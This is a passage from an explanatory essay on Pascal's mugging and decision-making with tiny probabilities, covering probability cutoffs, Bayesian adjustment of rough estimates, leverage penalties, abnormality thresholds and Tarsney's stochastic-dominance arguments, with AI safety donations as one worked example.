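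A milder version avoids the fee by holding that the last ticket is neither better nor worse than the first. But Tarsney (2023), in *Against Anti-Fanaticism*, argues that anyone who wants to reject fanaticism in every case must also allow circular rankings, give up a minimal form of dominance, or deny that every outcome could be better or worse.

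## Setting tiny probabilities aside for lack of evidence

The devil's tickets in Beckstead and Thomas's story come with exact probabilities, and the dispute is over how much weight those probabilities deserve. Estimates about long-term catastrophes are much shakier. The journalist Dylan Matthews, whom Slate Star Codex's *Stop Adding Zeroes* (2015) quotes, doubts that anyone understands AI risk well enough to tell whether a charity lowers the odds of doom by one minuscule amount or by another that is dozens of zeros smaller. The difference can decide everything. If 10⁵⁴ people may live in the future, lowering the risk of extinction by 10⁻²⁰ saves 10³⁴ lives in expectation, and lowering it by 10⁻⁶⁰ saves a millionth of a life. (The essay's answer is that people who worry about AI generally agree that such arguments are on weak ground, and seldom use them.)

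Someone who shares Matthews's doubt can still maximise expected value, and only has to decide how to treat a probability she doesn't trust.

### Known chances and coarse credences

Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, uses a roulette wheel to distinguish known chances from credences about what the world is like. In a well-run casino, 18 of the wheel's 38 pockets are red, so the chance of red is 47.4 per cent. In an unfamiliar casino, you might think it equally likely that the wheel is fair and that someone has rigged it to land on black every time. Your credence in red is then half of 47.4 per cent, or 23.7 per cent, but that figure mostly reflects your ignorance of the wheel. The probability that a fair coin first lands heads on the hundredth flip is tiny, but we know exactly what it is. Pascal's one in 10 quadrillion is a guess, because he has no theory on which one mugger in every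 10 quadrillion pays.

Rethink Priorities lists four objections to rounding small probabilities down to zero:

1. The rule ignores outcomes that matter. As in Kosonen's interceptor case, nobody who ignores such chances would fire one of a billion missiles that each have a one-in-a-billion chance of stopping an asteroid.
2. It gives no help with choices below the cutoff. Someone offered one of two free missile launchers should prefer a one-in-a-billion chance of success to one in 2 billion, but she has rounded both to zero.
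3. It makes the principles of rational choice change abruptly. She prefers a 50 per cent chance of success to 49 per cent, and 10 per cent to 9 per cent, until she reaches the cutoff and the principle stops applying for no apparent reason.
4. The cutoff itself is arbitrary.

These are serious problems for anyone who rounds down known chances. Rethink Priorities thinks rounding down is easier to defend on the grounds that our evidence is poor. Evidence lets us distinguish probabilities only so finely. A weather forecaster may be able to tell a 10 per cent chance of rain from a 30 per cent chance, but not 11 per cent from 12. When two probabilities are too close together for us to distinguish on the evidence, we may treat them as the same. We can therefore treat 50.001 per cent as 50 per cent and, for the same reason, sometimes treat 0.001 per cent as zero.

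Very small credences are especially likely to be too imprecise to use, as an example based on Monton's work shows. A mugger asks for your wallet, which contains a dollar, and promises you a billion dollars tomorrow. You think there is about a one-in-a-billion chance that he will pay. But if you keep the wallet, a second mugger might offer you 2 billion. If the chance of that is above one in 2 billion, you should keep your dollar for him. Nobody can tell whether the chance is one in 2 billion or one in 3 billion. Monton adds that when a decision is life-changing, we should prefer a choice that we wouldn't reverse after a tiny adjustment to the probabilities.

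On this view the cutoff is less arbitrary, because it depends on how fine the evidence is. Some arbitrariness remains, as Rethink Priorities admits. For example, if you are 75 per cent confident that the chance of a second mugger is above one in 2 billion, it is unclear whether that is uncertain enough to let you round the chance down. The principles of rational choice also stay the same below the cutoff. Maximising expected value is still the right aim, but we can't tell which option achieves it. When the probabilities are below the cutoff, someone who can't tell from her evidence which of two launchers is more reliable has no reason to prefer either. If she later learns that one is more reliable, she can use the probabilities again when comparing them.

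The remaining objection, that rounding down ignores important outcomes, is the hardest to answer. Rethink Priorities replies that such outcomes may matter a great deal, but that we know too little to take them into account rationally. This reply is much less plausible in the missile cases than in the mugger cases, where it is plausible.

### Zero, or a range that excludes zero

Suppose the evidence shows only that a missile's chance of stopping the asteroid is somewhere between zero and one in 900 million. Success would save 8 billion people, and firing costs the equivalent of four lives, so the break-even probability is one in 2 billion. If the chance is one in 900 million, firing saves about nine lives in expectation and is worth the cost, but if the chance is zero, it saves none. The evidence fits both ends of the range equally well, so it gives the operator no reason to choose zero over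 one in 900 million.

Rethink Priorities says that this case casts the most doubt on rounding down. It responds with the philosopher Sarah Moss's idea that, when the evidence leaves a range of reasonable credences, you may base a decision on any of them and choose which one for practical reasons. Wrongly assuming that the missile is useless could lead to 8 billion deaths, while wrongly assuming that it might work wastes the equivalent of four lives. The operator therefore has good reason to adopt a higher credence and fire.

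This gives the right answer about the missile, but it weakens the defence against Bostrom's mugger. Pascal can also compare the two possible mistakes, losing his wallet or missing out on 1,000 quadrillion happy days. If large stakes are a reason to adopt the higher credence, the mugger can supply that reason by promising more. To resist him, Pascal needs some other possibility that favours keeping his wallet.

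Poor evidence can also leave a range that doesn't include zero. A sheet of office paper measures zero on a ruler marked in centimetres, but we know it has some thickness, and a thousand sheets make a pile about 10 centimetres high. If engineers know that missiles of this type sometimes hit their targets, the operator's range might run from one in 5 billion to one in 900 million. Rounding to zero would then mean choosing a figure her evidence rules out. Rethink Priorities concedes that its defence may not work in such cases. It also mentions the opposite problem, that rounding down could be permissible nearly everywhere. Someone who takes seriously a theory on which everything that happens was bound to happen may find that almost every range includes zero, because on that theory whatever doesn't happen had no chance of happening.

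### Chances that may cancel

The missile looks worth firing partly because the example includes only one unlikely possibility. Rethink Priorities adds others, such as a one-in-5-billion chance that a terrorist will steal the missile and use it to knock a harmless asteroid towards the Earth. A one-in-a-billion chance of success is still five times the chance of that disaster. But if each estimate could be wrong by a factor of ten, disaster could be 20 times as likely as success. There may also be possibilities nobody has thought of.

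This leads to the argument that remote possibilities cancel out. An act may be as likely to cause a vast harm as to prevent it, and if so, the two possibilities add nothing to its expected value. Rethink Priorities cites Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg for the claim that we can ignore improbable events when they are symmetrical in this way. The same argument applies when the probabilities are large. Suppose a bomb has a red wire and a blue wire, and cutting one disarms it while cutting the other sets it off. If you have no idea which is which, you have no reason to prefer red to blue, but you have an excellent reason to find out before you cut either.

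Balfour's mugger is probably right that the two grocery shops aren't exactly equally likely to lead to the end of humanity, but that doesn't tell the shopper where to go. Suppose the difference between the shops is one in a trillion, and she thinks it equally likely to favour either of them. The expected difference is then

½ × 10⁻¹² − ½ × 10⁻¹² = 0,

even though she is certain that the real difference isn't zero.

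Even a slight leaning upsets this balance. If she leans towards one shop by 51 to 49, the expected difference becomes 2 × 10⁻¹⁴. With 10¹⁶ future lives at stake, that is worth 200 lives, more than enough to decide where she buys her groceries. So she must either have no leaning at all or have some reason to disregard such a slight one. She may have a reason to disregard it because her evidence is so coarse. She can imagine how choosing either shop might lead to war, and nothing she knows makes one story more plausible than the other.

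Evidence can show which of two opposing possibilities is more likely. An armed robber who demands your wallet might conceivably be planning to shoot only people who hand theirs over, but what we know about robbers makes it far more likely that he would shoot only those who refuse. A telescope that finds a dangerous asteroid gives people a chance to deflect it, and the ways finding it could do harm are much less direct. The evidence is weaker for AI safety research. People who try to make something safer usually succeed more often than they make it more dangerous, but such research can backfire. Rethink Priorities warns against counting the chance that a new technology will avert an AI catastrophe while leaving out the chance that it will hasten one.

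There is less reason to treat the opposing possibilities as equally likely with Bostrom's mugger than with the grocery shops, because a promise is evidence, however weak. A man who says he will reward Pascal for paying is presumably a little more likely to do that than to reward him for refusing. If Pascal thinks so, the possibilities don't quite cancel, and the mugger can increase the remaining expected gain by promising a larger reward. Pascal might reply that he could find a better use for the money, or meet someone next year with a more convincing claim to magical powers, but he has no good way to estimate those probabilities either.

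### Adjusting an estimate that is too good to be true

Another way to treat an unreliable estimate is to move it towards what experience would lead us to expect. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, proposed this in *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011). He compares a restaurant that has three reviews averaging 5 stars with one that has 200 reviews averaging 4.75. Most people would trust the second average more. A website that ranks beers accounts for this by adding ten imaginary reviews to each beer, all with the site's average score of 3.66. The same adjustment would give the first restaurant 3.97 stars and the second 4.70.

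For charities, Karnofsky starts with a prior, which is what you believe about an action's value before you see the estimate. He assumes that the prior and the estimate's error both follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, whose width statisticians measure by its standard deviation. Let the prior have mean m and standard deviation s, and let X be an estimate whose error has standard deviation k. The adjusted value is an average of the two, weighted by how precise each is:

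(m/s² + X/k²) ÷ (1/s² + 1/k²).

If m is 0 and s is 1, this simplifies to X/(k² + 1), so a precise estimate, which has a small k, keeps much of its value. Karnofsky's point about muggers concerns estimates so rough that the true value could easily be zero or twice the claim. In that case k equals X, and the adjusted value is X/(X² + 1). The next table compares the two cases.

| Claimed benefit (X) | Adjusted, if the error stays at 1 | Adjusted, if the error is as large as the claim |
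|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 5 | 0.1 |
| 100 | 50 | 0.01 |
| 1,000 | 500 | 0.001 |

In the last column, a larger claim has a smaller adjusted value because an estimate of 1,000 with an error of 1,000 is almost no help in deciding whether the true value is 0, 1 or 2, and under the prior it is already very probably in that region. Karnofsky contrasts this with discounts that people choose for convenience. Someone who assumes that a claim of one million has a 99.99 per cent chance of being worthless may feel very cautious, but she still values it at 100, whereas the formula gives one millionth.

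As several readers pointed out under the post, this is a way of calculating expected value properly when the raw estimate is poor, so it is consistent with maximising expected value. Karnofsky doubts that people can usually make the adjustment with explicit numbers, and prefers relying on experience and several independent lines of evidence. GiveWell's *Modeling Extreme Model Uncertainty* goes further and objects to expressing all doubt as a single adjusted probability, since this treats a well-understood gamble and a poorly understood one as equivalent whenever the final figures match.

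The mugger's argument fails here because of both the shape of the prior and the roughness of his claim. Under a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, the probability that an action is worth 100 or more has over 2,000 zeros after the decimal point. Such a prior rules out vast benefits before anyone has made an estimate. It also fits known facts poorly, since vaccination in poor countries can save lives hundreds of times more cheaply than typical life-saving programmes in rich ones. Ord, commenting under the post, agreed that rough estimates need adjusting but denied that the right distribution for Pascal's mugging is normal, or even log-normal (a bell curve for the logarithm of the value, which allows much larger extremes).

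The result also depends heavily on the width of the prior. Another commenter, David Barry, considered an estimate of $100 per life saved from the top 5 per cent of charities in a field. A typical charity in that field saves a life for about $4,500 if the middle 95 per cent differ in cost-effectiveness by up to a factor of 10,000, but for about $260 if they differ by only a factor of ten.

With a less restrictive prior, the adjustment doesn't defeat the case for reducing existential risk. Suppose the chance that a charity saves at least X lives per million dollars is (10/X)^1.5. Then one charity in 1,000 saves at least 1,000 lives, and one in a million saves at least 100,000. Saving 100,000 lives is a hundred times as great a benefit but a thousand times as rare, so evidence ten times as strong would make up the difference.

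Kosonen's example shows how much doubt the argument could withstand. A donor can either save 2.5 lives from malaria or lower the risk of an AI catastrophe by one in 10 billion, which would save a million lives in expectation if there are 10¹⁶ future lives. Suppose the one-in-10-billion estimate is either right or worthless. The AI safety gift is still better if the estimate has more than a 1-in-400,000 chance of being right. With 12 trillion future lives, one of Kosonen's lower estimates, the chance would have to be above 1 in 480. A sceptic could reasonably put it lower than that, but would have to explain why.

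Karnofsky later agreed that the adjustment doesn't rule out charities that work on existential risk. It counts against those that point to the size of the stakes but offer no strong argument that they can make a difference.

### A penalty for claiming great influence

The economist Robin Hanson proposed the rule that, before you look at any other evidence, your chance of being able to affect N people is about 1 in N. If one person's choice decides the fate of N others, only one person in that group of about N has such influence, so you are very unlikely to be that person when N is large. Yudkowsky calls this a leverage penalty. It keeps the expected number of people affected at about one, however many the mugger threatens.

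Evidence can overcome the penalty. Evidence that is a million times more likely if the mugger is telling the truth than if he is lying raises the expected number of lives from about one to about a million. Evidence is usually measured in bits, each of which doubles the odds. Offsetting a prior of 1 in 10⁵⁰ takes about 166 bits, because 2¹⁶⁶ is about 10⁵⁰. Offsetting the penalty on a future of 10²⁴ people takes only about 80 bits.

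Some everyday observations supply even more evidence than this. A shuffled pack of cards can be in about 8 × 10⁶⁷ orders. If a friend shuffles a pack and reads out the order, her report takes you from a prior of 1 in 8 × 10⁶⁷ for that order to near certainty, which requires about 226 bits of evidence. You believe her because someone who was mistaken or lying would be extremely unlikely to name that order. The mugger's statement is much weaker evidence, because a liar can say "10⁵⁰ people" as easily as an honest wizard can.

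A sceptic may object that nobody ever gets 166 bits of evidence for a surprising claim about the world, because hallucinations, fraud and faulty arguments are far more common than 1 in 10⁵⁰. If there is a one-in-a-million chance that something would produce the same evidence when the claim is false, the evidence can multiply the odds by at most a million. Yudkowsky answers that we have to be equally suspicious of the prior. If you allow a one-in-a-billion chance that the leverage penalty is a mistake, and the claim would have a prior of 1 in 1,000 without it, your overall prior is at least one in a trillion, and 40 bits are enough to overcome it.

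For large enough numbers, though, the penalty is insurmountable. In *Pascal's Muggle*, Yudkowsky imagines a stranger who offers to save a googolplex of lives (10 to the power 10¹⁰⁰) for five dollars. You give this a probability of less than one in a googolplex. Even if he then snaps his fingers and a giant silhouette appears, it seems that you should still believe his offer is bogus, because you would need about 3 × 10¹⁰⁰ bits of information to change your mind, and no human being could take in that much. Yudkowsky finds this hard to accept, and a rule that no experience could make you give up does seem closer to a refusal to learn than to caution.

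The penalty's rationale, that few people can have great influence over others, also doesn't apply to Bostrom's mugger, who offers all the happy days to Pascal himself. Pascal would need a separate reason to think that enormous rewards for one person are improbable in proportion to their size.

### Ignoring the abnormal

Martin Smith, in *In Defence of Normic De Minimis Expected Utility Theory*, identifies the risks we may ignore by their abnormality rather than their probability. A possibility's degree of abnormality is how much more explanation it would need if it were true than if it were false, given the evidence. For example, if a thorough test finds no radioactivity in some building materials but they give off a lot of radon, a radioactive gas, something must have gone wrong that needs explaining. On Smith's theory, it is rational either to ignore states whose abnormality is above a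 threshold and maximise expected utility over the rest, or to maximise expected utility over all states.

An event can be improbable without being abnormal. If you win a fair lottery with a billion tickets, your win needs no special explanation, because some ticket had to win. So lotteries in which every outcome is improbable needn't be a problem for Smith, though they are a serious one for probability cutoffs. The mugger's magical powers, by contrast, would be abnormal, because they would need a great deal of explanation.

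Lundgren and Stefánsson, who had already argued against probability cutoffs, make three objections to this theory. One is that it violates dominance, because someone who ignores a very abnormal state may choose an action that does worse in that state and no better in any other. Smith says he could accept this, since if it is legitimate to ignore the state, it is also legitimate to treat the actions as equally good. He also suggests breaking the tie by ordinary expected utility, which would rule out the worse action. Like the tie-breaks for probability cutoffs, this has no effect if the better action costs even a cent more.

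Lundgren and Stefánsson also object that the theory lets people ignore dangers they could deal with cheaply. Diabetes and Addison's disease are abnormal conditions, but doctors can treat them effectively. Smith replies that abnormality depends on the evidence, and that a patient's symptoms may make the disease the most natural explanation. Lyme disease is a harder case for him because it may cause no symptoms at first. He imagines someone with no symptoms and no known tick bite who is deciding whether to book a trip abroad. Smith says this traveller may surely ignore the possibility that he has early Lyme disease, but may have to consider it if he then finds signs of a bite. This seems right about the trip, but Lundgren and Stefánsson were worried about cheap precautions. If the traveller could take a reliable test for a few pence, Smith's theory would still allow him to skip it.

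Their last objection is that we should never ignore the most extreme harms, such as those from high radon levels in building materials. Smith answers that knowing levels are low on average doesn't make a high level in one sample abnormal, so his theory wouldn't let a builder ignore that possibility on that basis. But he accepts that his theory sometimes lets people ignore extremely severe possibilities, and considers this an advantage. He returns to Balfour's shopper, who might collide with an envoy and indirectly cause a nuclear war. A shopping trip with that result would require a lot of explanation, so she may ignore the possibility and choose a shop by price and distance. But Smith also permits ordinary expected utility reasoning, so she could equally well drive to the more expensive shop to reduce the risk of war.

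Smith doesn't say where the threshold of abnormality should be, so the question of why the line belongs in one place rather than another arises for abnormality as it does for probability. But the threshold can't be converted into a probability, and neither can the criteria in the other proposals. Under any of them, you could dismiss a stranger's story about a secret plot to end the world and still take seriously an asteroid you thought equally likely to end it, because astronomers have evidence for the asteroid's probability.

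## Background uncertainty and views that permit either choice

Someone can accept an estimate of a tiny probability without doubting the evidence and still deny that she has to act on it. Maximising expected value obliges her to take a long shot if the prize is large enough, while a probability cutoff forbids it if it requires any sacrifice. Tarsney (2019), in *Exceeding Expectations*, proposes a theory that requires people to maximise expected value in ordinary cases but permits either choice when the probabilities are very small.

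### Stochastic dominance as the only requirement

As in Wilkinson's Indus Valley argument, option O stochastically dominates option P if O is at least as likely as P to reach each level of value, and more likely to reach some level. In Tarsney's example, a Heads ticket pays $1 if a fair coin lands heads and a Tails ticket pays $2 if it lands tails, so the Tails ticket stochastically dominates the Heads ticket.

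| Chance of winning | Heads ticket | Tails ticket |
|---|---|---|
| At least $0 | 100% | 100% |
| At least $1 | 50% | 50% |
| At least $2 | 0% | 50% |

The Tails ticket isn't better in every case, because it pays nothing on heads. But it stochastically dominates the Heads ticket.

Almost everyone who works on decision theory agrees that we shouldn't choose a stochastically dominated option. However good an outcome you hope for, the option that dominates it is at least as likely to turn out at least that well. Tarsney goes further and holds that, under uncertainty, you may rationally choose an option if and only if no other available option stochastically dominates it.

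On its own, a rule that only forbids dominated options seems far too weak. Suppose that only saving lives matters, and you can have either a 50 per cent chance of saving 1,000 people or a 51 per cent chance of saving ten. Neither option dominates, because the second gives you a slightly better chance of saving anyone at all. The rule therefore lets you choose the second, even though it saves about 495 fewer lives in expectation.

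### Methuselah's box

Tarsney answers that we never choose in isolation. He imagines Methuselah, the only conscious being who will ever exist, making a single choice between 100 happy years for certain and a 1-in-10 chance of 1,500. The gamble has an expected value of 150 years, but neither option dominates, and Tarsney thinks Methuselah may choose either.

Now suppose that a box will later add a random number of years to whatever he gets, where negative numbers mean unhappy years. The number follows a Cauchy distribution, a bell-shaped curve with very thick tails. It is as likely to be negative as positive and has a 50% chance of falling between −10,000 and 10,000. The table gives his chances of reaching three possible totals.

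| Total years | Sure 100 years | Gamble |
|---|---|---|
| At least −10,000 | 75.16% | 75.22% |
| At least 100 | 50.00% | 50.16% |
| At least 1,500 | 45.57% | 45.73% |

The gamble also has the better chance at every other level, so it now dominates. Methuselah could defend the sure option without the box by saying that it guaranteed him 100 years. Once the box is included, neither option guarantees that, and the gamble makes it more likely.

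Tarsney argues that anyone who cares about the total value of the world is in a similar position. She doesn't know how much happiness and suffering there is beyond her influence, and this background uncertainty has the same effect as the box. For that to be true, the uncertainty has to be independent of what she chooses and of how her choice turns out.

To see when the effect occurs, we first compare O and P without the background. Δ(x) is the probability that O yields at least x minus the probability that P does. If O is Methuselah's gamble, Δ is −0.9 for levels up to 100 years and +0.1 for levels between 100 and 1,500 years. Multiplying these values by the widths of their ranges gives a loss of 90 years and a gain of 140 years, so the gamble's expected value is 50 years higher.

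If every background total were equally likely, only the comparison of 140 with 90 would matter. But some totals are more likely than others. Let R be the largest ratio between the background's probability densities at two points no further apart than the best and worst payoffs, which here means 1,500 years. Tarsney's Upper Bound Theorem states that O stochastically dominates P if

∫Δ⁺(x) dx ÷ ∫Δ⁻(x) dx > R,

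where Δ⁺ is the size of O's lead at the levels where it is ahead and Δ⁻ the size of its deficit where it is behind. For Methuselah the left side is about 1.56 and R is about 1.16, so the gamble dominates. Stretching the background brings R closer to 1. With a wide enough background, then, any option with a higher expected value comes to dominate, however small its lead.

This works only if the background's tails are thick enough. In a normal distribution, the density falls ever more steeply towards the extremes, so R has no limit. Pomatto, Strack and Tamuz, who discovered the effect independently, show in *Stochastic Dominance Under Independent Noise* (2018) that it requires thick tails. According to *Background risk and small-stakes risk aversion* (2020), a thick tail on the bad side alone doesn't ensure that the option with the higher average dominates. If that option has a lower best payoff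 and the upper tail is thin, it has less chance of reaching the very highest totals.

### Where the obligation runs out

To show how the theory treats long shots, Tarsney assumes modest background uncertainty, with a 95 per cent chance that the background value lies within 500 lives' worth of its centre. Someone can do nothing or take a gamble with an even chance of causing one death and a smaller chance of saving a number of people. Tarsney gives figures for saving 2 people and 2,000 people, and the same formula gives the other figures.

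| People saved if it succeeds | Chance needed for higher expected value | Chance needed for dominance |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25% | 25.2% |
| 20 | 2.5% | 2.7% |
| 200 | 0.25% | 0.43% |
| 2,000 | 0.025% | 0.30% |
| 2 million | 0.000025% | 0.30% |

With two lives to gain, she has to take the gamble almost as soon as its expected value is positive. With 2,000, she has to take it only once the chance of success is 12 times the break-even probability, and with 2 million, about 12,000 times. At probabilities between those in the two columns, she may take the gamble or decline it. Beyond about 2,000 lives, the prospect of saving more lives barely changes the probability at which she has to accept.

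Tarsney's Lower Bound Theorem explains why. If β is the background's probability density, O can stochastically dominate P only if

max Δ(x) > max ∫Δ⁻(x − y) β(y) dy,

where each maximum is over all levels x. In other words, O's greatest lead in the chance of reaching any level must be larger than its greatest deficit after averaging over the background. For a long shot with probability p against saving s people for certain, this becomes

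p > (1 − p) × m,

where m is the highest probability that the background total falls within any one range s lives wide. The size of the prize doesn't appear in this condition, so a larger promise can't satisfy it.

The background's spread is the width of the narrowest range that has a 50% chance of containing the total. If s is small, m is roughly s divided by this spread. Tarsney thinks the spread is at least a billion lives for someone who cares about the whole universe. The boundary for choosing a long shot over saving one life for certain is then a probability of around one in a billion, or lower. If the alternative is saving 1,000 lives for certain and the background is the same, the boundary is about one in a million.

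He says this doesn't establish a general threshold below which we may ignore probabilities, because the boundary depends on the background uncertainty and the size of the sure good. The boundary also applies to the total probability of a set of outcomes, so dividing a catastrophe into many versions doesn't bring it below the boundary. It also passes the coin test that is a problem for fixed cutoffs. If both options go ahead only after 40 heads in a row, an option that dominated the other before still does. And if 70,000 donors pool their gifts, the chance of success and the number of lives they could have saved for certain both rise 70,000-fold, so the verdict normally stays the same.

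### How much depends on the background

This argument assumes that the person cares about the total value in the world. If she cares only about the difference she makes, there is no background value to add, and she may choose the 51 per cent chance of saving ten people. Tarsney replies that the total only has to be one of the things she cares about. She can also care about keeping promises, for example, provided such concerns are small compared with the spread of possible background values.

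It may still seem strange that her duty to people nearby could depend on her doubts about distant galaxies. Tarsney can answer a utilitarian that other people's happy years count just as Methuselah's own do, so the two cases are alike. The comparison is harder to accept for someone who thinks she owes something to the particular people near her.

Tarsney gives three reasons to think the background has thick tails. Thin tails would require someone to be far more confident that the world's value is −19 trillion than that it is −19 trillion and one, and nobody has evidence that precise. The universe also extends beyond the part we can observe, with no known upper limit on its size. On one prior that cosmologists have proposed, doubling the volume of a finite universe reduces its probability density only to about a third. Finally, a person who is unsure which distribution is right should average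 them, and any thick-tailed distribution in the mixture makes the average thick-tailed too.

These are good reasons to expect thick tails, but they don't determine how wide the background uncertainty is, and the wider it is, the less freedom is left to choose either option. Suppose Bostrom's Pascal counts everyone's happy days, at 20,000 to a life. If the background has a spread of a billion lives, the probability below which he may refuse to give up one sure day is about one in 20 trillion. His credence in the mugger's promise is one in 10 quadrillion, so he may keep his wallet. If the spread were 100,000 times wider, a large enough promise would oblige him to hand it over. Tarsney accepts this kind of result. He says that if background uncertainty makes a seemingly Pascalian gamble dominant, we have discovered a better argument for taking it.

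A comment on *Layman's summary of resolving pascallian decision problems* suggests that uncertainty about the background could itself remove the freedom to choose either option. Someone who takes several background distributions seriously may find that the long shot dominates on one of them, which gives her a reason to prefer it. The comment adds that she may be just as unsure which option has the higher expected value.

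An infinite universe is a further difficulty, because adding to an infinite total may not increase it. Tarsney has no complete answer, but he points out that if an action doesn't change the chances of the infinite outcomes, stochastic dominance can still rank options by their finite outcomes, even though their expected value may be undefined.

### Whether reason requires anything more

Sempere (2022), in *Infinite Ethics 101*, finds it absurd to leave two options unranked whenever neither dominates, and would use dominance only as a backup when expected values fail. Dominance works well in such cases. For example, an ordinary St. Petersburg ticket and one with an extra dollar on every prize both have infinite expected value, but the second dominates because it pays more in every outcome.

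Zhao, in *Ignore Risk; Maximize Expected Moral Value*, argues that we should think of each decision as part of a larger series, and that all but the most risk-averse people would prefer a series in which we always choose the option with the highest expected value. This is persuasive when the series is long enough for the gambles to even out. But a thousand gifts that each have a one-in-10-billion chance of averting a catastrophe together have only a one-in-10-million chance, so a cautious donor might reject the whole series.

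Tarsney also offers a more modest conclusion for people who reject his full theory. They can keep standard expected utility theory, which already forbids dominated choices, and take background uncertainty into account. Even someone very averse to risk must then rank most ordinary gambles almost exactly by the expected number of lives saved. Her utility function would determine what she should do about long shots.

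### Against requiring the safe choice

Many people think it would be irrational to accept a long shot, not just permissible to refuse it. Tarsney calls this view anti-fanaticism. Permissivism, the view between anti-fanaticism and fanaticism, requires neither choice. In his 2023 paper, Tarsney argues that anti-fanaticism, in the form that would matter in practice, has unacceptable consequences.

That form has to cover small changes to probabilities that aren't themselves small. Humanity has a substantial chance of surviving and a substantial chance of dying out whether or not a donor gives to prevent extinction, and her gift moves a little probability from extinction to survival. An anti-fanatic therefore needs something like the rule that, for some improvement and some probability, making the improvement whatever happens is always better than shifting that much probability or less from a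 worse outcome to a better one.

The next table shows what goes wrong. The rule's probability is set at 1 in 3 to keep the table short. The three cases are equally likely, and each improvement raises an outcome by one level.

| Option | Case 1 | Case 2 | Case 3 | Average level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| B | 1 | 5 | 5 | 3⅔ |
| C | 2 | 2 | 6 | 3⅓ |
| D | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Changing from A to B adds one level in every case and then takes away four in case 1. The rule favours the change because the added level is certain and the loss has a probability of only 1 in 3. It favours C over B and D over C for the same reason. But D gives level 3 for certain and A gives level 4 for certain, so A is better than D. If the probability in the rule is one in a million, a million changes lead to the same kind of result.

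Anyone who keeps the rule has to reject one of three principles:

- Acyclicity: if you prefer each option in a series to the one before, you don't prefer the first to the last.
- Minimal dominance: you prefer a better outcome for certain to a worse one for certain.
- No best or worst outcome: any outcome could be better, and any could be worse.

The last of these doesn't mean value has no upper limit, since improvements could become ever smaller. Tarsney thinks acyclicity is the only one an anti-fanatic could plausibly deny. If she ignores only changes in probability below 10⁻¹⁵, the shortest cycle in her preferences could have a million billion steps, and a trader would struggle to exploit it. He still considers the cycle a serious drawback.

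Views with an upper limit on value avoid the cycle because they sometimes break the rule. Suppose extinction is unlikely and survival would almost certainly lead to a world close to the limit. A sure improvement then adds very little value, because the world it improves will probably be excellent already, and even a tiny reduction in the risk of extinction can be worth more. Tail discounting also breaks the rule, since it gives full weight to a reduction in risk from 50 per cent to just under 50 per cent.

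Tarsney constructs a version of discounting, quantile discounting, that does follow it. It lines up two options' outcomes from worst to best and compares them percentile by percentile. If one option is ahead over a narrow enough range of percentiles, and the other is ahead over a wide enough range, the first option's lead is ignored, however large it is. This rule would reject any sufficiently small reduction in the risk of extinction, whatever the starting risk, but it produces the cycle.

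### Preferences with gaps

The cycle isn't an equally strong argument for fanaticism. To get even a weak form of fanaticism from the table, Tarsney has to replace acyclicity with transitivity and add completeness, the assumption that for any two options you either prefer one or regard them as equally good. At some point in the series you must then prefer to stay where you are, which means preferring a small shift in probability to a sure improvement. Tarsney is inclined to reject completeness, and he recommends that people who dislike fanaticism allow gaps in their preferences, where they neither prefer one option nor regard the two as equal. Adding a dollar to one of two equally good options would make you prefer it, but it needn't when there is a gap.

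Someone with such gaps could begin with only one preference in the table, for A over D. She treats each choice she makes as a preference she must respect from then on. She can exchange A for B and B for C, but she must then refuse D, because her choices commit her to ranking C at least as high as A. She avoids a certain loss by refusing D.

She only narrowly avoids it. In the version with a million cases, she could make 999,999 exchanges before refusing. By always choosing the sure improvement, she would go from level 1,000,001 for certain to a one-in-a-million chance of level 2,000,000 and otherwise level 999,999. Tarsney grants that going this far might be unreasonable, though he doesn't think it obviously irrational.

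In *A Dominance Argument Against Incompleteness*, Tarsney, Harvey Lederman and Dean Spears argue against many forms of incomparability in value. A defender of incomplete preferences would have to show that preferences between gambles can be incomplete even if all the outcomes are comparable.

### Deciding whether to fund prevention

In Kosonen's example, a donor can spend $10,000 on bednets, which would save 2.5 lives, or on one of three efforts to prevent a catastrophe. If the future holds 10²⁴ lives, all three efforts have a far higher expected value than bednets. The table applies Tarsney's rough boundary to them and assumes that the gift's success is independent of the value of the rest of the world.

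| Spread of the background, in lives | Boundary | AI safety (1 in 10 billion) | Pandemics (1 in 50 trillion) | Asteroids (1 in 33,000 trillion) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁹ | 1 in 400 million | Optional | Optional | Optional |
| 10¹² | 1 in 400 billion | Required | Optional | Optional |
| 10¹⁵ | 1 in 400 trillion | Required | Required | Optional |
| 10¹⁸ | 1 in 400,000 trillion | Required | Required | Required |

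If a donor may fund catastrophe prevention but doesn't have to, she makes no mistake by doing so or by buying bednets instead. Learning that the future might hold 10³⁰ lives wouldn't change that, but evidence that her gift to prevention was much more likely to work could. She might decide based on how much she minds the likelihood that funding prevention would achieve nothing.

Her choice may still constrain her later ones. Suppose she buys bednets that are sure to save 2.5 lives and passes up a one-in-10-billion chance of preventing a catastrophe. The following year, she can buy bednets that are sure to save five lives or take half that chance of preventing the same catastrophe. If she follows Tarsney's policy of respecting her past choices, she has to buy the bednets again, because they now save more lives and the alternative is less likely to work.

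A view that permits either choice is less helpful to an official who spends public money. Two officials with the same evidence and values could reach opposite decisions without either being irrational, as they could if people chose their own cutoffs. An official could look for a reason that doesn't depend on her own attitude to long odds, such as the benefit to people alive today, which Shulman and Thornley use to justify precautions by the US government.
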